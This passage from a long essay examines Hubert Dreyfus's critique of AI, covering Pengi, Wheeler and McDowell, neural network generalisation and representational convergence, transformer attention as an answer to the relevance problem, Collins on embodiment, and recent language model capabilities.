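### A penguin without a plan

In the other MIT project, two graduate students, Philip Agre and David Chapman, wrote Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo. In their paper *Pengi*, they grant that people make plans, but say that underneath any planning people are always deciding what to do now. They wanted to find out how far a program could get by doing only that. In Pengo, a penguin kicks blocks of ice at hostile bees, and a block slides in a straight line until something stops it. Agre and Chapman (1988) explain in *What are plans for?* how Pengi controls the penguin without a plan or a stored model of the board.

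Pengi represents objects by their role in what the penguin is doing, such as *the-bee-I-am-chasing* or the block it is about to kick. A conventional program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34. In Pengi, different bees fill the same role at different times, and the program treats them all alike. Agre and Chapman call this *deictic* representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who is speaking and where.

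In their worked example, no block is in line with the bee. The penguin can still hit the bee by kicking a block to the right, so that another block stops it directly above the bee, and then kicking it down. A planning program would work out four steps: go to the left of the block, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it again. It would make the last kick because it had reached step four. Pengi may well make the same moves, but it picks each one from what is on the screen at that moment. It makes the last kick because the penguin is next to a block that is in line with a bee, with nothing in between. Pengi doesn't have to repair a plan if the bee has moved by then.

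Behaviour can also have a pattern that no rule specifies. *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes on this approach, describes a penguin with one rule for running away when chased and another for kicking through any wall in the way. The penguin runs, hits a wall, kicks through it and runs again until the chase ends, though neither rule specifies repetition.

Pengi regularly did "silly things" in situations Agre and Chapman had not wired it for, and they thought a harder game might need a plan. They expected the plan to work like directions given to a person. Agre's directions from his flat in Boston to the subway were to go left out of the door, down to the end of the street, straight over Essex, left up the hill and first right. Three people who did not know the area followed them without difficulty, though Essex Street had no sign at that corner and the directions left out a fence and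 a parking lot. The walkers worked out the missing details when they got there. Anyone who gives a machine instructions about what people want is relying on it to fill in missing details in the same way.

Dreyfus thought that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself had, because Pengi responds to possibilities for action and not to objects with properties. But he thought Pengi shared a fault with Brooks's robots, because its programmers had also decided in advance everything that could matter. When a block in the right role was close enough, a rule produced a kick, and nothing that happened in one game changed what Pengi responded to in the next. Dreyfus acknowledged that Agre had never claimed to be on the way to building a human being, so this is more a limit of the program than a mistake. Both projects did away with detailed stored models without solving the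 relevance problem, which suggests that this problem is separate from the dispute over representation. Dreyfus thought both lacked learning, and a system can learn with or without representations.

### Wheeler's compromise

*The-bee-I-am-chasing* stands for something, but it is not a representation in the full sense, since Pengi cannot use it to think about a bee that is somewhere else. The philosopher Michael Wheeler thought a Heideggerian theory of the mind needed states of roughly this kind, and in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) he called them *action-oriented representations*. A robot might, for example, register an obstacle as close and slightly to its left, and keep this information just long enough to steer round it, without any information about what the obstacle is or where it stands in the room. Wheeler expected such representations to work alongside continuous, direct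 interaction between brain, body and surroundings.

Dreyfus answered that Wheeler had misread Heidegger, for whom all practical problem solving takes place against a background of familiarity that involves no representations. He also thought the relevance problem would return, because a system with many action-oriented representations still has to find the ones relevant to its current situation. Wheeler had made this problem the test for any new approach, and at the end of his book he asked readers to give some credence to his "informed intuitions" about it.

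Dreyfus's point about relevance is weaker than it looks. He writes as if the system had to pick from a collection, but the robot doesn't pick anything, because the obstacle causes the representation when it is useful. This leaves open why an obstacle has this effect and a shadow does not, but a system without representations raises the same question about its responses. For people, Dreyfus answers that experience has tuned them to respond to the changes that mattered before. Experience could equally well tune which representations a system forms.

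In a note to the same paper, Dreyfus comes close to accepting a representation. He suggests adding a form of reinforcement learning to Freeman's model, in which the brain learns how much reward to expect as an action goes on. If a rabbit finds it cannot get at a carrot, the expected reward drops and the rabbit tries something else, such as dragging the carrot away. Dreyfus insists that the rabbit need not expect any particular goal state. But its expectation of reward is about the future, can be wrong, and changes what the rabbit does. It therefore seems to be a representation that guides action, even if it is much thinner than a map or a plan.

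### McDowell and the exchange of 2007

The philosopher John McDowell cared less about what goes on in the brain than about whether skilled action belongs to people's lives as rational beings. Dreyfus had criticised him in a 2005 address to the American Philosophical Association. Dennis (2015), in *Mind, reason, and being-in-the-world*, recounts how this led to an exchange in the journal *Inquiry* and then to a book with thirteen further contributions. McDowell holds that concepts are at work in everything adults perceive and do, even when they are not reflecting. A woman who catches a Frisbee without thinking could immediately say what she was doing if asked. In McDowell's view, she would be expressing something she knew as she acted, not working it out afterwards.

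Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, began by admitting two misunderstandings. He had assumed that concepts are always general and so miss what is particular to a situation, but McDowell allows concepts as specific as a hammer's being too heavy for this job. He had also assumed that McDowell thought the mind stands back from action, which McDowell denied. Cheng, in *Self, Action, and Passivity*, describes how Dreyfus then stopped contrasting skilled coping with detached rule-following and instead contrasted it with any action in which people are aware of themselves as the ones acting.

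People who are learning or being coached are involved in what they do but also monitor themselves. Dreyfus argues that the experience of coping at its best has no "I" in it. He quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's description of a person running after a streetcar, who is aware only of things that attract and repel. He had also heard a chess grandmaster say that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position. Dreyfus still counts such movements as a person's own, because the person can stop them and takes responsibility for them.

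Solicitations matter most to Dreyfus's case in his dispute with McDowell. A door *affords* going out to anyone of the right size and skill, whether or not they want to leave, but it *solicits* only someone on the way out. If a solicitation were just an affordance plus a desire, it would give the person a reason to act, and McDowell's account would fit. Dreyfus says that people absorbed in what they are doing do not find these two parts in their experience.

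Dreyfus also challenges McDowell's reasoning. He argues that although adults can nearly always become aware of what they are doing, it does not follow that this capacity is at work when they are not using it. A person who can speak French is not using French to tie a shoelace. Dreyfus can fairly ask McDowell for an argument, but his own reasoning has a similar gap. *Two Forms of Deliberation*, a paper that sides with McDowell, objects that Dreyfus starts from cases in which reflection interferes with skill and concludes that concepts can play no part in skill. McDowell can agree that thinking about a throw may ruin it, because he does not equate using a concept with stopping to think.

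Dreyfus and McDowell argued over the case of Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees player who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base. McDowell suggested that Knoblauch had started trying to control each movement within the throw as if it were a separate action. Dreyfus said this could explain the collapse, but maintained that ordinary monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, is enough to break the flow and make performance worse.

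Dreyfus could not count on the support of other phenomenologists. *Mindedness mindlessness and first person authority* challenges his claim that his position has a long history in phenomenology. Dreyfus conceded that Heidegger might be on McDowell's side, since Heidegger wrote that some awareness of oneself accompanies everything people do. Sartre's account is also a problem for Dreyfus, because Sartre admitted that when he looked back on running, he could not help remembering himself as the one running.

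The outcome of the debate between McDowell and Dreyfus matters less for AI than its length suggests. *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010) identifies a good deal of common ground, including the importance of bodily skills and of telling what a particular situation calls for. McDowell's concepts are not rules that someone could list and program, so symbolic AI would not be vindicated even if he were right.

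### Whether experts think while they perform

Experiments can at least test whether paying attention to a skill makes experts worse at it. In 2002 the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues had experienced footballers and beginners dribble a ball around cones. As Dreyfus would expect, the experienced players were slower when they also had to report which side of the foot had just touched the ball than when they had to listen for a particular word, while the beginners did better when they attended to their feet.

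The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, disputes this kind of evidence in *Thought in Action* (2016). Good players do not normally care which side of the foot touches the ball, so the task may distract them instead of showing how their usual thinking affects their play. She draws on her own experience and on reports from other performers and athletes of planning, concentrating and adjusting details as they perform. She rejects the general view that experts perform best when they don't think about what they are doing, though she does not deny that some kinds of attention do harm.

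Evidence from chess gives Montero some support. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' games at normal and rapid speeds and found more serious mistakes in the rapid games. If grandmasters played almost entirely by intuition, extra time should not help much. In *Mind Over Machine* the Dreyfus brothers had accepted that experts deliberate when they have time, though mostly to examine their intuitions rather than to calculate from rules. Montero's evidence therefore counts mainly against Dreyfus's 2007 claim that monitoring one's own performance reduces it to competence at best.

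Montero, like Dreyfus, relies heavily on what skilled people say about their experience. Dancers may misremember what they were thinking, just as Sartre may have misremembered an "I" chasing the streetcar. But if she is even partly right, experts' accounts of their work are better evidence of what guides it than Dreyfus allowed. A machine could then learn something from people's explanations that it could not learn by watching them.

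## Neural networks and what counts as similar

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks partly because they might show that intelligent action does not require a theory, by which he meant a set of basic elements of some area and the principles that relate them. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that networks might prove Heidegger, the later Wittgenstein and Rosenblatt right that people act intelligently without such a theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn what to do with them case by case, without ever forming a theory of their physics.

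In the same article, the brothers warned that networks might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Their objection was about generalisation, and they developed it further in the introduction to the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book.

### The argument from generalisation

The argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligent network must generalise. Once it has learned to give a certain response to some inputs, it should give that response to other inputs of the same type.
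2. Any set of examples fits many definitions of the type.
3. Nothing in the examples makes one definition the right one. People mostly agree on one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.
4. A network lacks this sense, so its designer supplies it by restricting what the network can learn.
5. The network's good generalisations therefore show the designer's intelligence, not its own.

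The brothers were thinking of intelligence-test questions that ask how a sequence continues. After 2, 4, 8, most people expect 16, because each number is double the last. But 14 also fits, if the steps grow from 2 to 4 to 6. By the same reasoning, a network that gives an unexpected answer may still have generalised. It may have been using a different definition all along, which the new case revealed.

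Researchers call the set of generalisations a network can learn its *hypothesis space*. A designer who allows only rules of the form "multiply by a fixed number" has ensured that the network will continue the sequence with 16. Dreyfus did not object to this in toy problems, where everyone knows what a reasonable answer looks like. He argued that in ordinary life the right generalisation depends on the context, and a designer cannot build in the right response to contexts that nobody has foreseen.

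Hubert Dreyfus imagined a system that treats mirror images as different things but groups together things that cast the same shadow or have some red on them. He wrote that we would call such a system stupid rather than credit it with a new insight. He thought the kind of bodies people have leads them to see symmetrical objects as similar. He and his brother Stuart suggested that, to generalise as people do, a network might need the brain's size, structure and starting connections, along with human needs, emotions and a vulnerable body.

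Few researchers would dispute the first three steps. Dreyfus could cite a 1992 paper by the statistician Stuart Geman and colleagues, who concluded that networks need some built-in preference among generalisations to learn hard tasks from a realistic number of examples. The last step is much weaker. Children are born with brains that favour some generalisations, and adults correct their mistakes, but nobody concludes that a child's intelligence belongs to evolution or to its parents.

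Another reason Dreyfus called the intelligence borrowed is that the trainer who corrects a network decides which answers are right and has to notice when they stop being right. His example is the 1973 oil crisis. A network trained on earlier data would have kept giving answers that no longer fitted, and even its trainer might not have known the new ones. Human experts were also at a loss, but they could at least see that something had changed.

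### The tank and the weather

Dreyfus illustrated the argument with a story in which the US Army trained a network on photographs of a forest, some with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network learned to sort these photographs and others that were not used in training, but it failed on new pictures the researchers later took in the same forest. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures showed the forest with tanks on a sunny day and without tanks on a cloudy day. The network had learned to detect shadows, which Dreyfus called "just as legitimate as detecting tanks".

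This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions and traces none of them to an original report. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, which pictures came from the sunny day and how the mistake was discovered. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles in about 1963 on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this.

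A project of that kind did exist. Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, and Kanal remembered it working well enough for the army to classify the reports. An early study for the project described a processing step that removes overall brightness, which would have prevented the mistake in the story. The Dreyfus brothers seem to have had their own doubts about the story, since they called it a "legend" in a 1992 article. Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks* that the word is missing from the almost identical passage in Dreyfus's book.

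The argument requires only that such a mistake be possible, so the story doesn't have to be true. But without the story, Dreyfus had no evidence of how often networks make such mistakes. Later researchers documented real ones. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, which helps predict pneumonia if it is much more common in one system than in another.

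Such failures are usually partial. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program (not a neural network) to recognise cars in one collection of photographs, then tested it on another. Its score fell from 57 to 36 per cent, so it had learned something about both cars and the collection.

### What the NETtalk networks shared

Dreyfus also made a claim that researchers could test. Defenders of theories expected a trained network to discover the important features of its subject by itself, in the *hidden units* between input and output. If it did, intelligence would depend on a theory after all. Dreyfus replied that any hidden unit can be described as detecting some feature, even if that feature is only membership in the set of inputs that activate the unit. As a stronger test, he said researchers should train several networks on the same task from different starting connections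 and see whether the same higher-order features appear in all of them. He wrote that "no such invariances have been found."

Dreyfus's evidence was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* described it in 1987. The network received seven letters at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one. Early in training it could tell vowels from consonants but used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so it babbled. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it got 95 per cent of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same child, without further training, it got 78 per cent right. This score counts correct sounds, so listeners' skill at making sense of garbled speech cannot explain it, although Dreyfus reported some critics' suspicion that the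 result owed much to that skill.

To find out what the hidden units were doing, Sejnowski and Rosenberg took 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". They measured the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units for each pairing, then grouped the pairings that produced similar activity. Vowels separated completely from consonants. Vowel pairings tended to group by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by sound. They repeated this with three networks that started from different random connections. The final connections were completely different, and no unit in one network had a recognisable counterpart in another, but the groupings were the same in all three, apart from some details.

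So the networks did share structure at the level of groups of units. Dreyfus addressed this in a note, arguing that the shared structure did not count as a theory of the subject because it reflected the correct pronunciation as well as the letters. This is a poor reason, because the subject was pronunciation, and any theory of it has to relate letters to sounds. A trained NETtalk also receives only letters, so its hidden units can reflect the sounds only because the network has learned to derive them from the letters. In the same note, Dreyfus withdrew a different argument from 1988, that each new correction would change what the units detect. He now saw that this assumed what he had to prove, because a network that had found the right features would need no more correcting.

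### Agreement between larger networks

Three small networks are weak evidence either way. In 2015 Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale by training the same image network several times from different random starts. Only some features appeared every time. As with NETtalk, groups of units often matched across networks where single units did not.

Other studies compare networks that also differ in design and training data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple adjustable connection. If the combination works well, the two networks must organise their information in compatible ways. Stitching succeeded with one network trained on photographs of objects and another trained on photographs of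 places. Researchers have also found single units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision networks.

Huh and colleagues then measured which inputs each network treats as similar, which is close to Dreyfus's question. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs whose lists are closer together count as more similar. If two networks share four of their ten nearest neighbours for a photograph, the overlap for that photograph is 0.4. The score for the two networks is the average overlap across all the photographs. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other, while the weaker ones differed in many ways.

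Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it placed near each other matched the pictures a vision model placed near each other. They proposed that networks of all kinds are converging on one statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. The agreement was still modest, with scores between language models and a leading family of vision models reaching only about 0.16 out of 1, although chance alone would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures.

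Part of the trend came from how similarity was measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can look alike by chance. Networks that use more numbers for each input get higher scores on some measures even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

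Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and a standard measure of the pair's overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, they become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. For instance, two models might both place a beagle next to a terrier but differ in how much further away they place a wolf.

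Newer work mostly confirms some convergence, but how much depends on what researchers compare. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two models of the same kind. Among language models, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong agreement on the overall arrangement of sentences and weaker agreement on close neighbours, nearly the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the training procedure and objective determine which tests of similarity separately trained models reliably pass.

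Dreyfus's claim that networks share no higher-order features is therefore wrong. His conclusion about theories may still hold, because two networks could agree about which things are similar without either having a theory, in the sense of a set of elements and principles. Agreement also doesn't show that the networks have found the similarities people care about, since networks that learn from the same sort of photographs could all pick up the same shortcut. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that high scores may reflect accidental correlations, and that a better test would look at how networks use their representations in tasks.

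### Whether more data is enough

Many researchers would now answer Dreyfus that a network can acquire a human sense of similarity from enough varied data, so it does not need to start with one. A single photograph of a tank on a cloudy day counts against the weather rule. If the network also has to recognise a thousand other kinds of object, in pictures by thousands of photographers, a shortcut that works for tanks will help little with the rest. Huh and colleagues argue more generally that each added task leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them.

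For a long time designers did much of the narrowing themselves, as Dreyfus said. Engineers who train image networks commonly flip photographs left to right, crop them, and make them brighter or darker, but keep the same label. This trains the network to classify a photograph the same way despite these changes. Flipping, for example, trains it to treat mirror images as similar, a similarity that Dreyfus traced to the human body.

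But networks have come to depend less on such help from designers. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, a network with far fewer built-in assumptions about images than its predecessors. It did worse than them when trained on about a million pictures but matched or beat them when trained on about 300 million, so the additional data made up for much of what designers used to build in.

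The training method can also favour some generalisations without anyone intending it. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that separate training runs of a simplified network end in matching representations. Most of the settings that fit the data equally well do not match in this way, so the agreement comes from how training arrives at a solution. Dreyfus considered only the designer and the human brain as sources of a sense of similarity. The training method is a third source, though the generalisations it favours may not match the ones people would make.

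Dreyfus had already encountered a neural network that generalised better than he expected. This 1992 backgammon program learned by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and it evaluated new positions well enough to play like a good tournament player. Dreyfus noted that this surprised its designer, and suggested that backgammon might not require accurate generalisation. The same suggestion would be hard to defend for today's language models, which respond sensibly to questions and stories that nobody has written before.

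A follower of Dreyfus can reply that the data already reflect what matters to people, because people choose what to photograph and write the captions. They do, but this doesn't show that a designer has to foresee every context. Dreyfus also believed that people get much of their own sense of similarity from growing up in a culture, so he could not object merely because networks get theirs from people. He would have to show that networks miss something when they learn it this way.

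### Where people and networks differ

Some evidence suggests that neural networks judge similarity differently from people. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer named one of the two, people went by shape about 96 per cent of the time and a standard image network 22 per cent. Scale has closed most of this gap, since a much larger network that Google described in 2023 went by shape 87 per cent of the time.

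In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs, too slightly for people to notice, so that a network would mistake a dog, for example, for a cat. They labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures of this kind. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network recognised cats in unaltered photographs far more often than chance. It had learned from patterns that distinguish cats from dogs but that people cannot see. This is a much better example for Dreyfus than the tank, because the network generalised correctly, but not in the way a person would.

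Researchers have also compared people's and networks' judgements of similarity directly, by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. In 2023 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a vision network's size had almost no effect on how well it matched people's choices, while its training data and training task mattered much more. The networks captured some human categories well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as things connected with royalty or sport. These are probably harder because objects like a crown and a throne belong together through their place in human life rather than their appearance.

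Language models may do better here, since people write about crowns and thrones together. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from a language model and a model that also takes images. The similarities they found resembled those in human judgements, and people could interpret most of the dimensions behind them. Neither model has a human body, so models can evidently learn a good part of the human sense of similarity from text and pictures.

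Muttenthaler and colleagues showed in the same year that researchers can also teach networks our sense of similarity directly. They trained one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices and used it to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely and did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. Dreyfus was right, then, that sharing this sense helps a network generalise, but a network can acquire more of it from human judgements than he expected. It is harder to test how far this extends to judgements of right and wrong, because people agree less about which moral cases are alike.

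## Language models, bodies and relevance

People judge what matters in a new situation partly by its likeness to earlier ones, so Dreyfus's doubts about similarity led him back to relevance. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, he returned to the circle from the story of Jack's birthday, where knowing which features matter depends on knowing what sort of situation it is, which in turn depends on knowing which features matter. He called this the "circularity of relevance" and now raised it against machines that learn.

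### The manager and the pinch hitter

In his example, the owner of a baseball team gives the manager a computer full of statistics about the players. Late in the last inning, the manager replaces batter A with batter B, who hits a home run and wins the game. The owner complains anyway, because B has a lower batting average than A. The manager answers that B has a higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner replies that B has a lower average against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. Each new statistic can change which batter looks better, and Dreyfus concludes that only experience lets a manager see which statistics matter.

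One home run does not show that B was the better choice, and a statistician need not rely on a single average. A calculation could combine the effects of daylight, the pitcher's throwing arm and general ability, but someone would still have to decide which of the countless facts about a game to include. Dreyfus considered a way for a machine to learn which facts are relevant. David Chapman, who co-wrote Pengi, had proposed it with Leslie Kaelbling. Their program starts by treating no feature as relevant. It then counts what happens when each feature is present or absent, and marks a feature as relevant if it makes a clear difference.

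Dreyfus objected that some features matter only in combination, and 30 features that can each be present or absent already give more than a billion combinations. A feature may also matter in one situation but not in another, so the program would need separate counts for each situation. And there is no limit to the number of features that might matter, but nobody knew how a program could add new ones when its list proved too short.

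Yet he also wrote that "something vaguely of this sort is probably what the brain does". He thought the brain could do this because it has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, far more than any computer he could foresee. His objection to learning relevance from statistics was therefore mostly about quantity. A machine might do it with enough connections, or with a method that did not need a separate count for every combination.

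### How attention weighs context

Language models have such a method, called *attention*. In 2017, researchers at Google made it the core of the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, the model updates each word's list with information from the words before it, and attention determines how much comes from each.

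Lenat's sentences about Mary make a good example, because "it" is the dog if she wants it and the window if she presses her nose up against it. When the model reaches "it", a layer works as follows:

1. It calculates a *query* from the list for "it", and a *key* and a *value* from the list for each earlier word. These are also lists of numbers.
2. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score for each earlier word.
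3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. To do this, it raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Engineers call this step *softmax*.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds them up, and uses the result to update the list for "it".

Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first roughly for things people want and the second for surfaces, and only two earlier words count, "dog" and "window". Let the key for "dog" be (2, 0) and the key for "window" be (1, 2). After "presses her nose up against", the query for "it" might be (0, 1). The scores are 0 for "dog" and 2 for "window", and the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so "it" gets most of its new information from "window". After "wants", the query might be (1, 0). The scores are now 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so "it" gets more from "dog". Real models use much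 longer lists, whose numbers rarely have such neat meanings, and they scale the scores down before the third step.

The two queries differ because an earlier layer has already passed information from "wants" or "nose" to "it". In Dreyfus's circle, identifying the situation and finding the relevant words each require the other to be done first. A transformer avoids this by doing both gradually, across layers. An early layer weighs the words roughly, the result changes the queries in the next layer, and those queries produce a better weighting.

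Each layer also runs several attention calculations in parallel, and these can pick up different kinds of connection. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives the example of a sentence about a "closer", a "ground ball" and a "double play". Together the words indicate that the subject is baseball, and that context determines what each word means. Shakeri reads machine learning through Heidegger and sympathises with Dreyfus, but accepts that attention can find relevant features without an endless regress of rules.

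Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that produce the queries and keys. It adjusts them by correcting the model's predictions of the next word. The model uses the same numbers for every sentence, so it doesn't need a separate count for each combination of features. A passage of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 pairs of words to compare, and a passage twice as long contains about four times as many. By contrast, 1,000 features that can each be present or absent have more than 10^300 possible combinations. The designer also doesn't have to list the possible features, because a passage can mention anything, such as a racehorse's hay fever.

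The number of connections also turned out to matter less than Dreyfus thought. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, less than a hundredth of his figure for the brain. Yet Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, grant that language models of its generation "seem to know which facts are relevant" in many situations. They deny that the models understand anything, so they had no motive to exaggerate this ability.

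Attention leaves some of Dreyfus's questions open. It picks out the right words in a new case only if the model generalises from its training as people would. It also weighs only what is already in the model's input, whereas a good manager might go and ask whether the pitcher's shoulder hurts. Dreyfus thought that a person's sense of what is relevant also guides their eyes and hands as they look for more. A language model cannot do this on its own, but engineers now connect models to search engines, files and screens. What a model finds there becomes part of its input at the next step.

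### What models can do now

In 1992 Dreyfus thought substantial progress towards AI that learns as the brain does was "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future. By late 2026, language models that can run programs and act on the results often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for a model released that autumn, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The model had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. According to OpenAI, it can also do research online, install and test software, and track down faults it sees on a screen. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

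Solving an open problem in mathematics takes a good sense of relevance, since thousands of known results might help at any point but few do. But Dreyfus always expected computers to do best where the rules are complete and explicit, as they are in a formal proof. A better test of his argument is work in which nobody can say beforehand exactly what a good result would contain.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested language models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to people. The two best models scored 65 per cent on average.

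Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

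A follower of Dreyfus could cite these results as support for his critique. Which finding matters most depends on what a research group and its readers care about, and a system that settles for its first attempt may lack the tension that Dreyfus said a tennis player feels when a stroke is slightly off. But there are more ordinary explanations. Employees spend months learning what their colleagues consider important, and much of this is never written down where a model could read it. Developers also find it easier to train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Whichever explanation is right, a model that scores 82 per cent on such work has found most of what the graders were looking for, and Dreyfus's argument gave no reason to expect that.

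### Madeleine and the talking lion

These models learned mostly from text, without a human body. Dreyfus had argued since his 1967 paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" that this could not work. Lenat answered him with the case of Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands for everyday tasks. Yet she was fluent and well informed, because people had talked to her and read to her all her life. Lenat argued that if she could understand the world without acting in it, so could a computer.

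Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body. It had an inside and an outside, other people moved it around, and she had physical and emotional feelings, so she could put herself in other people's place. Sacks's account partly supports him. Her hands had normal sensation, and at sixty, with encouragement, she began to use them and later made sculptures. But she already spoke fluently by then, and Lenat's argument required only that.

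Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, also disagreed with Dreyfus about the body. In *Embedded or embodied?*, his review of the 1992 edition, Collins (1996) asked whether intelligence has to be part of a society or have a body. He accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found serious underlying faults. One of his main complaints over the years was that Dreyfus confused the body of an individual with the bodies of a community.

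Dreyfus said that chairs make sense only to creatures whose knees bend as ours do. Collins imagined a talking lion cub raised among people. He argued that it would learn to recognise chairs from the way people around it talked about them, although its own legs were no good for sitting. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins made the general point that a language depends on the bodies of its speakers, but an individual can learn it without having such a body.

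Collins used the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to talk expertly about a practice without being able to do it. He acquired it himself over years among physicists who study gravitational waves. Collins (2008), in *The New Orthodoxy*, describes a test in which such physicists questioned him and a member of their field and could not tell which was which. In similar tests, colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision, because they had heard others talk about colour all their lives. Collins thought that large projects depend on this ability, since their managers have to make good decisions about work they cannot do. Dreyfus rejected the idea, which, according to Collins, forced him to claim that no sports coach could be good without having played at the highest level.

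But all the people in these tests had human brains and a lifetime of sensation, and Collins came to think this mattered. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) called his earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty". Cats and dogs live in human homes and never learn to talk, so being surrounded by language is not enough. Madeleine had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies. She also had what Collins calls a *generalised body*, with a sense of up and down, front and back, and movement. He left open whether a machine would need a generalised body. But he thought a machine with a close enough copy of the human brain could join any human society just by taking part in its conversations.

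Language models are now the best evidence on the question, and they support Collins against Dreyfus. They have no sense of up or down, and their networks resemble a brain only loosely, yet they talk sensibly about chairs, colours and tennis. An individual system evidently does not need a human body to do this, as long as people with bodies have written enough.

But today's language models also routinely make a kind of editing judgement that Collins thought a machine could make only if it became a member of society, as children do. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) insisted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by its answers, without a place in "lived social life". He proposed a simple version in which the machine has to edit short passages. One contained the sentence "My spell-checker will correct weerd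 processor but won't correct world processor." An editor who follows the argument leaves both mistakes alone, because the sentence depends on them. Collins could answer that training on text is a way of joining society, but that would stretch the idea a long way, because nobody brought up GPT-3 as people bring up a child.

Collins did not think talk was enough to acquire a physical skill, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it. He noted that machines could already balance a bicycle, but thought no foreseeable machine could ride one in traffic, because that depends on understanding local customs. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through traffic in several cities. They need sensors, motors and practice to do this, but not a humanlike body.

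### Know-how that people left behind

Dreyfus believed in 1992 that AI researchers faced a dilemma. They had to either write down everything people understand simply by being human, or build a device enough like a human being to learn it as people do. Language models fit neither option, because they learn from text that people wrote for other purposes.

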